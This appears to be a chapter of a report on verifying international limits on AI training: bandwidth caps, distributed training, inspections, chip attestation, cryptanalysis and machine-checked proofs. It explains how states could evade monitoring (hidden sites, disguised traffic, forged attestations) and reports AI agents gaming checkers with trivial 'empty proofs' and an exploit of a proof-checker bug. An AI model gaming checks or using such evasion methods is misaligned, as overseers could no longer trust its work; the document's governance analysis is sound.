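They present all these figures as an illustration. The serving speed comes from a much smaller group of chips, and models that produce images or video would need far more bandwidth. A smaller pod would also need a lower limit, since half as many chips take about twice as long per step and so need half the bandwidth.

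### Distributed training since 2024

Both hundredfold savings were partly guesses. Google's DiLoCo method had worked with 500 steps between exchanges, but on a model with only 150 million weights. When another team used 1.1 billion weights, exchanging every 125 steps gave slightly worse results than standard training, and exchanging every 500 steps gave worse results still. The evidence for hundredfold compression came from fine-tuning rather than from training a model from scratch. Scher and Thiergart admit that multiplying the two savings is imprecise.

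The best check so far is a real training run that used computers scattered across the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-weight model that at least 70 participants helped train, each with eight or more powerful chips. Anyone with the hardware could join or leave. The model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as much text in a conventional data center.

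Participants exchanged corrections every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 values they sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. They kept whatever they left out and added it to later corrections, so most of the information arrived eventually. On average they sent

64 × (2 + 12) / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per weight.

Lidin and colleagues report a compression factor of more than 146, which is consistent with a baseline of 32-bit numbers. Relative to the 16-bit numbers in Scher and Thiergart's calculation, the factor is 73. The table applies this saving, and that of an earlier run called INTELLECT-1, to a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B in pods of 128 chips.

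| Run | Weights | Steps between exchanges | Compression | Total saving | Slowdown at 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 100 | 2 times | 200 times | 5,200 times |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 30 | 73 times | 2,200 times | 480 times |
| Scher and Thiergart's assumption | 405 billion | 100 | 100 times | 10,000 times | 105 times |

So the assumption was cautious. More than a year later, the largest run of this kind had achieved less than a quarter of the assumed saving. But its participants had little reason to save more, because they could send at up to 110 Mb/s and receive at up to 500 Mb/s, and their chips were already computing about 94.5% of the time.

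Companies are also finding ways to train models with less bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google that matched the quality of standard training on models with up to 9 billion weights, using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The main aim was to keep a training run going when chips fail. Companies thus have commercial reasons to do the research that would weaken a bandwidth limit, and they will probably continue whether or not any state plans to cheat.

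#### How much further the savings can go

To train at full speed under the 1 Mb/s limit with hundredfold compression, pods would have to take about 10,500 steps between exchanges, which may be too many. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the copies of the model drift apart as they train separately, so the average of their corrections becomes less useful.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates how fast the loss grows. Rahman, who works at the same institute as Scher and Thiergart did, built a simulator of distributed training from published experiments. For a model with 250 billion weights, the share of the computing that remains useful after H steps between exchanges is roughly

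1 − 0.05 × log₁₀(H).

The formula gives 90% for 100 steps and 80% for 10,500. If it holds over that range, a cheating state could use up the whole margin by giving up another tenth of its computing. However, Rahman fitted the simulator to experiments with models of at most 16 billion weights, and nobody has shown that the formula holds for so many steps. The Covenant run had somewhat more than 110,000 steps, so with 10,500 steps between exchanges, its participants would have exchanged corrections only about ten times. The simulator also includes a separate and often larger loss from averaging many copies.

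Compression could also go further, though the evidence is limited. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over long-distance fiber and found that corrections needed between 1 and 5 bits per value. That would limit compression to a factor of 16, but Reddy didn't test sending only the largest values, which Covenant's participants did to get well below one bit per value.

### Ways around the limit

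Developers could also split up the model instead of copying it, so that each pod holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a 1 Mb/s connection could carry these results for only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. Meta's training run processed 2.6 million tokens per second, so the bandwidth limit works well against this method.

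A bandwidth limit does not prevent training inside a single pod. Rahman's figures imply that 128 H100 chips, using eight-bit arithmetic, could perform 10²⁴ operations in about four months. A treaty that Scher and others proposed in 2025 would cap training for new models at that number of operations. The same pod would need about 12 years for the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Pods of this size therefore suit an agreement that permits fairly large models, and inspectors would have to shrink them as chips get faster.

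Changes in how developers train models could be harder to deal with. Scher and Thiergart warn that the bandwidth limit would become much less effective if most computing went into generating text for models to learn from, because the traffic through the switch would resemble that of serving users. Reinforcement learning, in which models make huge numbers of attempts at tasks, already works partly this way. The limit would still slow the delivery of updated weights to the pods, but not the attempts.

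The computing needed to reach a given level of ability also falls about threefold each year, according to the estimate Scher and Thiergart use. At that rate, the reduction would offset a hundredfold slowdown in a little over four years, even if nobody improved distributed training.

Finally, a state could use chips that inspectors don't know about. Rahman considers a developer who splits the hardware into sites that each have no more computing power than 16 H100s, the level at which the 2025 treaty proposal would require registration. With ordinary 100 Mb/s internet connections, 34 such sites could perform 10²⁵ operations within about two years, using about $31 million of hardware. The cost rises to about $119 million at 30 Mb/s and $2.8 billion at 10 Mb/s, so a strict bandwidth limit would work if it could be enforced.

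Rahman thinks nobody could enforce a bandwidth limit at hidden sites. These could be among homes and offices with fast connections, and there are too many customers to audit. Monitoring the traffic wouldn't help much either, because most of it is encrypted and the operator can vary its timing. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that INTELLECT-1 exchanged data only once every 38 minutes and could have delayed the exchanges further to hide the pattern. A bandwidth limit is therefore useful only for chips that inspectors have already found, and only when combined with measures that track where chips go.

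### Research speed and hardware speed

Between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, the total saving grew about elevenfold in 15 months. A further factor of 480 would allow full-speed training under the 1 Mb/s limit. If progress continued at the same rate, this would take

15 months × log(480) / log(11) ≈ 39 months.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If AI also doubled the pace of this research, the margin would last about 19 months. At ten times the old pace, it would last about four months. A state that could tolerate a tenfold slowdown would need only 24 months at the old pace, or 12 months at double that pace.

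A forecast based on two runs by different teams is unreliable and could be wrong in either direction. Neither team was trying to reach 1 Mb/s, so an effort with that aim might move faster. But however quickly AI agents come up with ideas, researchers have to test a new training method on large models, which takes weeks on thousands of chips. In Anthropic's April experiment, for example, a method that worked on small models made no measurable difference in the company's production system.

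The next table gives estimates of how long verification measures would take to introduce. Most are from Scher and Thiergart. The estimate for chips that count their own operations comes from earlier work cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which reviews 20 such mechanisms.

| Measure | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Inspections of data centers | Possible now |
| Switches that limit bandwidth between pods | Less than 2 years |
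| Secure processors added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years |
| New chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years, including wide adoption |
| Chips that can serve models but not train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production |
| Chips that count their own operations | 1.5 to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread |

If AI doubles the speed of research, a bandwidth limit might lose most of its margin at about the time the switches are ready. Inspectors could lower the limit on an installed switch without replacing it, as long as serving still works. Better text compression would help by letting serving work at a lower limit. Lowering the limit from 125 KB/s to 5 KB/s would gain about 20 months at the old pace of research, or ten at double that pace. Compression is a software problem with a clear measure of success, so automated researchers could also work on it for the inspectors.

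A limit built into the chips would lack this flexibility. Ansari describes an earlier idea, from a US government request for comment on export controls, to restrict chips to less than 1 GB/s of communication outside an approved group. Training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B with Covenant's methods would need only about 60 MB/s per pod. If manufacturers had built that limit into a generation of chips, research would have made it nearly useless for this purpose before the chips wore out.

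AI could speed up the design of new hardware more than its production and installation.

#### Chips that inspectors can't count

All of these measures depend on inspectors being able to find the chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, because the supply chain is narrow and a modest data center is easy to hide. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity.

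The narrow supply chain may not last. Ansari points out that the most useful mechanisms for a treaty are also the least mature, and that chip-making may no longer be concentrated by the time they are ready. Ordinary competition could end that concentration as more countries learn to make advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart think superintelligent AI might also find a new manufacturing method that could end it, though they don't describe the method.

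Even a brilliant new way of making chips would leave a lot of physical work. Somebody would have to build the equipment, obtain pure materials, and reduce the share of faulty chips, and intelligence agencies might notice the construction or the purchases. The danger for verification is that the agencies wouldn't know what to look for, because their lists of suspicious goods cover today's methods and they could update them only after learning of the new one.

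A more ordinary risk is that developers learn to use chips that nobody counts. If gaming cards could do a large part of a training run, inspectors might have to monitor consumer hardware, which would seriously harm privacy. Douillard and colleagues have already trained a model on two generations of Google's chips running at different speeds. Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence services would notice anyone collecting a very large number of gaming cards.

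### What people were building in 2026

By 2026, some of the development work that Scher and Thiergart had called for was under way. In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, profiled a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible.

Demand was growing faster than the group. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, responded with 23 policy recommendations. Several of them concern verification technology:

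- The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead an AI Verification Consortium together with industry, to build and deploy prototypes.
- The consortium would set up hardware on which government, companies and nonprofits could test their designs.
- It would run prize competitions with philanthropic money and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center.
- Two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would start their own programs.

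The think tank also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor AI computing without another state's cooperation. These are proposals, but their order makes sense because a complete data center would show whether switches, sensors and secure processors work together, and attackers could try to defeat them before a treaty relied on them.

An American consortium can't settle whether China would trust the results. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on November 24, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how the two countries could develop mechanisms that both trust. They group the options into three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say that practical arrangements will need more research and testing, as well as talks with authorities and industry. Joint development could be faster than letting each side work alone,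 because if one country's engineers designed a device in secret, the other's would have to search it for back doors before accepting it, and that search could take longer than designing the device together.

#### Is AI speeding up this work?

There are signs that AI helps with this research, but no good measurement of how much. Rahman used language models to find literature, fit the simulator to published experiments, write its code, build its website and check facts. These tasks are a large part of the work in such a project, but Rahman doesn't say how much time the models saved.

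Reddy also had an AI assistant write the code for the fiber experiments, which look for cheaper ways to train across several data centers. So AI is already helping both verification and the research that works against it by making distributed training cheaper. That research has the advantage of company budgets and a commercial product, while work on verification depends largely on public and philanthropic funding.

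Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems that suggest where AI could help most. Some are mainly software problems: deciding from intercepted traffic whether a group of chips ran only the declared job, recognizing code written to fool a partial repeat of a training run, and predicting how much power a given job should draw. Researchers can create honest and dishonest examples of each and score the results, which is the kind of work automated researchers do well. Other problems are physical, such as building sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and small computing clusters that both sides can guard. If AI speeds up only the software work, the physical work will determine when the system is ready.

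### Physical access as a substitute

Scher and Thiergart are optimistic mainly because they think states can often make up for missing technology by letting inspectors in. Purpose-built switches would be a convenient way to limit bandwidth, for example, but states could start by unplugging the fast cables between pods, and inspectors could begin checking cables almost immediately. Inspectors can also count chips and leave a camera behind, which avoids the need for chips that report their own location using a well-protected secret key. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now and cites an earlier study that found no technological obstacle to periodic visits.

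Access also makes simple technology more effective. Software can estimate what chips are doing from their power use and other outward signs, and Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy. But nobody has properly tested these classifiers against an operator who is trying to evade detection. Scher and Thiergart suppose that training might use 40% of a chip's capacity and serving 20%. A cheater could then disguise training as serving by running it at half speed, and a determined state might well accept that slowdown.

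Their remedy is to give inspectors temporary access to the code. The inspectors would confirm that the chips were running a particular job, record its pattern of power use and data traffic, and train a classifier to recognize that pattern. After they left, the classifier would flag anything that didn't match an approved pattern. Retraining it for each new kind of job would require a visit and some computing, but not a new generation of chips.

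An inspector who reads the code may learn secrets that a company or an army wants to protect. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live on site, with restricted contact with home, until what they saw was out of date. Rapid progress would help, since secrets would lose their value within months or a couple of years. An AI inspector might eventually reduce how much human inspectors need to see.

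Inspections are also hard to scale up. They take many trained people and show what a site is doing only during occasional visits, unless cameras or sensors monitor it in between. As distributed training improves, inspectors have to cover smaller sites and therefore many more of them. Inspectors would not find Rahman's 34 hidden sites however often they visited declared data centers, so Rahman recommends combining inspections with a register of chips, whistleblower programs and ordinary intelligence work.

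For declared sites, though, access has an advantage over most technical checks, because better algorithms don't make an inspector's count of cables less accurate. Better algorithms can make the permitted number of cables or chips too high, but the parties can correct that by changing a figure in the agreement. The greater weakness is political, since a government can send the inspectors home and plug the fast cables back in within days. Scher and Thiergart concede that the flexibility of their limit makes it easy to abandon as well as to adjust.

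## Cryptography and machine-checked proofs

No inspector can watch every data center all year, so most plans for verification also use evidence that the machines themselves produce. The operator controls those machines and may want to fake the evidence. Cryptography makes faking it impractical as long as nobody finds a weakness in the cryptography. In 2026, AI systems became good at finding such weaknesses and at writing proofs that a computer can check. A verifier can use these proofs without trusting the AI that wrote them.

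### What verification takes from cryptography

A digital signature uses two matching keys. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Finding a second file with the same fingerprint is impractical, so a developer can commit to a particular set of weights by handing over the hash while keeping the weights secret.

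Scher and Thiergart list both tools among the concepts that verification needs, along with secure boot, which means that a computer starts only software signed by a trusted party. A chip could combine the three to report what it is running:

1. The manufacturer stores a private key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it checks the signature on its built-in software, or firmware, before running it.
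3. The firmware computes a hash of the program and weights the operator has loaded.
4. The inspector sends a random number that nobody has used before, so the operator can't reuse an old answer.
5. The chip signs the hash and the number together. The inspector checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the hash with the one for the approved program.

The signed result is the chip's attestation. Baker and colleagues develop a fuller version, which they call a hardware-backed workload certificate, and discuss possible attacks on it.

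A developer may also want to prove something about a model without revealing the model. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose you want to convince a color-blind friend that two balls have different colors. The friend hides the balls, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You can always tell whether the friend swapped them, but if the balls were the same color you would have to guess, and your chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is which color. A developer could likewise prove that the model with a certain hash got a certain score on a test without revealing the weights, though for large models producing the proof still takes far more computing than running the test.

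These tools can fail in two ways. An attacker who extracts the private key from one chip can fake that chip's reports. Breaking the signature scheme is much more damaging, because the attacker can then work out the manufacturer's private key from its public key. They could use it to certify chips that don't exist and sign firmware that reports whatever they like, and the inspector would see only valid signatures.

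If the cryptography is later broken, an attestation that an inspector has already received and stored can still be trusted, because nobody could have forged it when it was received. But a spy can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it after the break. If an inspection involves sending encrypted weights or code, the encryption has to last for as long as the contents are sensitive.

### Four papers on lattices

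A large enough quantum computer could break the two older families of public-key cryptography, RSA and elliptic curves. The US standards agency, NIST, has therefore standardized replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. The security of both depends on how hard it is to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

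*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the standards use structured lattices, which are more efficient because they have algebraic properties that generic lattices lack. The most practical attacks ignored this structure, so cryptographers treated structured lattices as about as hard to break as generic ones.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers with results found by an internal research version of Claude, all with machine-checked proofs. One proves that a quantum computer could solve some structured lattice problems faster than previously known by exploiting their structure. The other three support the security of lattice cryptography. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shared the results with several outside cryptographers, who assessed them under the name Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial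 Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that some of the findings strengthen the theoretical basis for systems built on unstructured lattices, and that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems of that kind.

#### What "quasi-polynomial" means

The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which means that its work grows faster than polynomial but slower than exponential as the problem gets bigger. For a problem of size n, polynomial work grows like a fixed power of n, such as n³, while exponential work grows like 2ⁿ and soon becomes infeasible. A typical quasi-polynomial rate is n raised to the power log₂ n, where the exponent grows slowly with n.

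| Size n | Polynomial (n³) | Quasi-polynomial (n to the power log₂ n) | Exponential (2ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 1,024 | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2⁴⁸ | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |

Cryptographers want attacks to require exponential or near-exponential work, because a modest increase in key size then makes an attack infeasible. The same increase adds much less work to a quasi-polynomial attack.

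The formulas in the table are simplified, and the real attack costs far more at the sizes in use. CIRG gives its running time, ignoring less important factors, as

n^(poly(k) × log n),

where n is the size of each structured component of the lattice, k is the number of components, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. Suppose, purely for illustration, that poly(k) is k³ and the logarithm is to base 2. With n = 256 and k = 2, the attack takes 2⁵¹² steps. Doubling n raises this to 2⁶⁴⁸, but doubling k raises it to 2⁴⁰⁹⁶.

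The attack's advantage appears only as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n fixed at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing k.

#### Why the standards stand

CIRG estimates that even against the smallest versions of the two standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) quantum operations. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The best earlier attacks were already far from practical, and the new one takes vastly more work. The group calls the attack's scale "galactic", a term computer scientists use for algorithms that are better in theory but useless at any realistic size.

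NIST (2026) assessed the results and said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards. It also urged organizations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. CIRG points out that delay would prolong the use of older systems that a quantum computer could break with much less effort.

Even experts can misjudge such a result at first. Before seeing the paper, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. In a later update, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Aaronson added that the required computation is also exponential in a polynomial of the number of components, so the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve that dependence.

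CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. It recommends using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that people can replace a scheme quickly.

#### What a failed search is worth

CIRG treats Claude's failure to find a better attack on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that they are secure. As with automated elicitation, the value of a failed search depends on how hard the searcher tried, so CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems withstood attack, and how much effort they spent on each. Testers could reasonably ask for the same records when a company reports that elicitation found nothing dangerous.

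### RSA and the discoveries nobody has described

AI also helped set records against RSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had 829 bits. That month, people working with AI coding agents factored one with 862 bits and, 16 days later, one with 896. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organizations with large fleets of AI chips, according to PostQuantum.com. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in old 1,024-bit RSA. One affects older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk.

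These results matter mainly for old equipment, since current systems use longer keys. Some advances have no immediate practical effect. *Latest Quantum Security, PQC, Post-Quantum, Crypto-Agility News* describes a Google AI system's proof of a bound on factoring that mathematicians had sought since 1992, but the proof doesn't make factoring faster in practice.

On December 2, the NSA and two other US government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. They did not name the systems. The same day, the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

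In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes the common 256-bit curves but not RSA. The NSA also accepts a widely available combination of old and new methods that it used to advise against, which suggests that it is in a hurry. But in *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) note that the NSA never calls the listed algorithms weak in the guidance, and that none of them was approved for national security systems anyway. The list might therefore look much the same even if nobody had broken any of the algorithms.

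If Valsorda is right, verification has a problem, because elliptic-curve keys are short and quick to use, which makes them well suited to chips that have to sign reports. The secrecy is a problem either way. Some AI companies and the US government know which systems the discoveries affect, while Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, observes that the experts who could explain the situation are staying quiet. If a treaty between the United States and China had relied on an affected signature scheme, the United States would now know about the weakness and China would have to guess.

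### What people can update

Much of the internet can change its cryptography through software. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare. In 2025, NIST advised treating cryptography as a replaceable module and not hard-coding it, according to PQShield's *NIST finalizes Cybersecurity Whitepaper 39*.

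A chip that produces attestations can follow this advice only in part:

| Part of the check | Where it is | Can people change it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that verifies attestations | The inspector's computer | Yes |
| Software that prepares them | The chip's firmware | Yes, with a signed update |
| The chip's private key | Fuses or protected memory in the chip | Often not |
| The key and code that check the firmware | Usually read-only memory | Usually not |

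The last row can undermine the second. If the permanent code accepts an old type of signature and someone learns to forge it, they can install their own firmware. A signed update doesn't help, because the chip can't distinguish it from a forgery. Valsorda similarly argues that authentication in computer networks becomes secure only once no vulnerable root of trust remains.

Post-quantum signatures are also large. The smallest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve scheme, so a chip designed for the elliptic-curve scheme may not have room for ML-DSA. The NSA warns that buying equipment without post-quantum protection could lead to "costly hardware replacement". Replacing AI chips covered by a treaty would take years.

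Designers could reduce the risk by building in two signature schemes based on different mathematics and requiring both signatures to be valid. This protects against a break in either scheme, though the same advance in AI might break both. Designers could also make more of the verification code replaceable, but a cheating operator might then replace it too. To prevent this, the chip could accept an update only if both states have signed it, but either state could then block repairs, including urgent ones.

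AI may help most before anyone makes the chips. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. According to CyberScoop, the attack halves the effective strength of HAWK's keys. A drop from 128 bits to 64, for example, would cut an attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. Keys would have to double in size to compensate.

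HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. Qtonic Quantum's *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards* reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the public disclosure, although Anthropic had told them about the attack in June. No products used HAWK, so nobody had to replace anything. If manufacturers had built it into a generation of AI chips before the attack was discovered, the discovery could have made the chips' attestations much less trustworthy.

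### Proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

An AI system that reports no flaws in a program may have missed one or concealed one. A machine-checked proof avoids both problems. If an AI proves that a program can never do a certain thing, a small checking program can confirm every step, so people can rely on the proof without trusting the AI or knowing how it found the proof.

A proof can also support a negative claim, because it can cover every possible input and not just the ones somebody tested.

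Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, explain the method with a counter, which is a convenient example here because some proposed AI chips would count their own operations. The method has four parts:

- **Specification.** A precise statement of what the program must do. For the counter, reading it at the start must give 0, and reading it after an increment must give one more than before.
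- **Program.** The code that runs. Any design is acceptable if it meets the specification.
- **Proof.** An argument, in a language that computers can process, that the program meets the specification in every case.
- **Checker.** A program that accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic.

Suppose a programmer stores the count in 32 bits, as many devices do. The counter works until it reaches 4,294,967,295, and the next increment takes it back to 0. A test with a few million increments would not reveal the error. But there is no valid proof that the counter meets its specification, because it fails at that one value, so a sound checker would reject any attempted proof.

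People normally write the specification, and the AI can write the program and the proof. Only the specification and the checker need scrutiny. Two rival states could each run their own checker on the same proof, even if one state's AI wrote it.

#### From person-years to hours

Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C code. Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying it had taken about 20 person-years, of which roughly nine went into reusable tools and libraries.

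Agarwal and colleagues had AI agents do similar work on a smaller scale. They used seven specifications for databases that keep copies of the same data on several machines. One specification, causal consistency, requires for example that nobody sees a reply before the message it answers. Tests can't cover every order in which the machines might exchange messages, so these databases are a good subject for proofs.

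Ordinary coding agents tend to write the whole program first and try to prove it correct afterward. With Inductive Deductive Synthesis (IDS), agents write the program and its proof together in small steps, leaving placeholders for the parts they haven't reached. The checker examines each unfinished version. If the agents get stuck on the proof, another agent suggests intermediate steps or restarts the work with a new design.

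In one case, IDS first stored all of a machine's data as a single object, and the proof stalled because it had to cover all the data at once. IDS then gave each item its own small table, which split the proof into one easy case per item.

| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| seL4, by hand | About 20 person-years |
| A published causally consistent database, by hand | 9 to 12 months of expert work |
| The same specification with IDS | 10 hours and $148 |
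| Average for all seven specifications with IDS | 6.9 hours and $106 |

IDS succeeded on all seven specifications. Two standard coding agents, running GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with the same budget, each succeeded on only two.

The fair comparison is between the second and third rows, where Agarwal and colleagues estimate a speedup of about 200 times. Comparing 20 person-years with seven hours would be misleading, because the largest result that IDS produced had about 3,900 lines, including the proof, while the proof of seL4 had roughly 200,000. Experts also needed a few days to write six of the seven specifications, and the databases lack features a real product needs, such as adding machines while the system is running.

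But IDS has also proved properties of components of larger systems. It solved 838 of 849 proof tasks from real projects, including operating-system kernels. On 60 tasks from the Linux kernel, it solved 39, compared with 18 for the best earlier method.

The agents needed detailed feedback from the checker. When they learned only whether the checker had accepted their work, and not what was wrong with it, they succeeded in at most one of three attempts at any specification. Without proofs, choosing the best of 100 programs that GPT-5.4 wrote from the formal specification produced a correct program for only one of the four properties tested.

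Proofs that take little effort to produce would be most useful in verification for small programs with a clear purpose, such as the firmware that enforces a bandwidth limit or the code that checks signatures when a chip starts. The reduced effort matters most when a program changes, because every change requires a new proof. If the new proof takes only hours, inspectors can correct a program and prove it again before the next visit.

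#### Empty proofs

An AI can satisfy a checker without doing the job. In one experiment with IDS, an agent wrote a database that rejected every attempt to store data. The database met its consistency requirement because it never held any data that could be inconsistent. Similarly, a monitoring device could meet a requirement to send no false reports by sending no reports at all.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore added an audit, a simple script that looks for unproved assumptions and trivial solutions. With the audit, 20 of 21 runs produced a genuine proof, and the other ran out of budget. Without it, only 7 did, while 9 left something unproved and 5 produced a proof that was valid but trivial.

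False successes were more common here than detected cheating was in Anthropic's August experiment, but the remedy is better because the script follows fixed rules and doesn't depend on another model's judgment.

### Can anyone trust the checker?

The four-part method leaves only a few thousand lines of code to trust, but those lines can contain mistakes. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. Lean, the most widely used proof checker for such work, accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently.

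The disproof was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that it exploited a mistake in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, and an unrelated mistake in nanoda that its developer had just fixed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of receiving a full report on July 28.

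Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was skeptical of independent checkers, writing that none was known to have caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura's account, published two days later, gives some evidence against this view. An OpenAI system specialized in cybersecurity found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. A second checker therefore helps, as long as people keep it up to date.

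AI then helped with the repair. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. "Consistent" here means that the checker can't accept a proof of a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory contains none. Con-leche checked Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds.

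Relying on con-leche still requires some trust in the official kernel, which checked the proof about it, and in the compiler that turns it into a running program. To reduce the risk from a compiler mistake, Lean's developers also used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same procedure. The two versions use different compilers, which are unlikely to share a fault.

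The verified checkers came less than three months after the false proof. By November, mathematicians were using con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner, who led the work, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that better checkers became necessary because AI got so good at finding bugs, but has not yet seen an agent exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. This is probably the clearest case so far of AI first weakening a check and then strengthening it. It happened quickly because everything involved was software and anyone could test the result.

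### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker can't verify that a specification matches what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would notice this error because no proof could exist. A true statement that differs from what people meant is more dangerous, because the checker would accept its proof.

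Such mismatches are common. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code, and Xena reports that in around 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code stated it, but a reader who saw only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily assume so. For Anthropic's lattice papers, AI models compared the formal statements with the written ones.

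Long definitions make the comparison harder. Xena describes a machine-checked theorem about finite groups whose meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The computer scientist Richard DeMillo also warns, in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), that a formally correct proof may not match every claim people make about it.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, go further and argue that no AI can guarantee a faithful translation of ordinary mathematical language into Lean, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve in general. The result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out translating a particular short text correctly. But treaties are written in more than one language, in ordinary wording that is often deliberately vague.

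The parties could avoid the translation by negotiating the formal specification itself and attaching it to the treaty. They would still have to decide whether it covers what worries them. The counter's specification, for instance, doesn't require the chip to add one for every operation it performs. An operator could therefore run a forbidden training job without connecting it to the counter, and the counter would still meet its specification.

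### Hardware faults and properties without a definition

Every proof about software assumes that the hardware behaves as specified. The original seL4 proof also assumed that the compiler and some low-level code were correct. A manufacturer could add a hidden circuit that changes a result, and heat or radiation can flip a bit. A verified program can also leak a secret through its running time or power use if the specification covers neither.

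A proof also doesn't show that a machine is running the program that was proved correct. An inspector could check this with an attestation, but the attestation relies on the private key in the chip and on a signature scheme. Even if the proof is beyond doubt, the evidence that it applies to this machine therefore depends on nobody finding an efficient way to solve the mathematical problem behind the signature scheme.

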